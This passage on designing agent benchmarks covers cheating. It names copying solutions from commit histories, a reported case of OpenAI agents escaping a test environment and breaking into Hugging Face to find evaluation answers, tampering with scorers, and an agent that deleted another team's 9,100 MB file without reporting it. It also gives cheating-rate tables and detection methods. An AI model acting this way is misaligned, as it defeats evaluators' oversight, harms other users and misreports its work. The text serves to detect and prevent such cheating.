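An agent can also pass by finding the answer somewhere it wasn't supposed to look. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past changes). NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination. The model may never have seen the task in training, so checks for memorized answers won't reveal the problem. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes an extreme case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

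Long tasks are especially vulnerable to cheating because they give an agent more chances to take a shortcut. An agent with a 1% chance of taking one at each of 50 stages would do so at least once in 39% of its runs. Cheating also distorts measures of speed more than most other problems do, because an agent that finds the answer key seems to understand the whole system within a few actions.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. These are some of the rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA:

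| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates depend on the scenarios, so they don't predict how often these models would cheat on a codebase benchmark. But the differences are large enough to change a ranking if the designer doesn't check for cheating.

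Cheating and poor comprehension can look alike. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent may have known about the other team and crossed a boundary, or it may never have found out because it failed to understand the system. Its earlier actions may show which happened, so the benchmark should save complete records of its runs.

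People can't read every record of a long task, so the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a language model search the records for actions outside the permitted scope. The model misses some cases, so UK AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts whose use a program can detect, so it doesn't rely on a model's judgment. In the worked example, the designer could plant a file that looks like an answer key and contains distinctive wrong answers. An agent that gives those answers has relied on the file, though just opening it while searching isn't wrong.

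Prevention is simpler where it's possible. The designer can remove later versions of the code, block internet access and keep the tests and the true map outside the agent's environment. This takes some care. Zhu and colleagues report that in KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast programs for graphics chips, correct results stayed in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

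The designer also has to decide how to score runs in which an agent cheated. Suppose an agent passes honestly in 60 of 100 runs, cheats in 10 and fails in 30. Counting the cheating runs as successes gives a score of 70%, and leaving them out gives 67%. Agents may cheat mostly on tasks they can't otherwise solve, in which case leaving those runs out makes the benchmark easier for agents that cheat. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives 60%, and the designer can report the 10% cheating rate beside that score.
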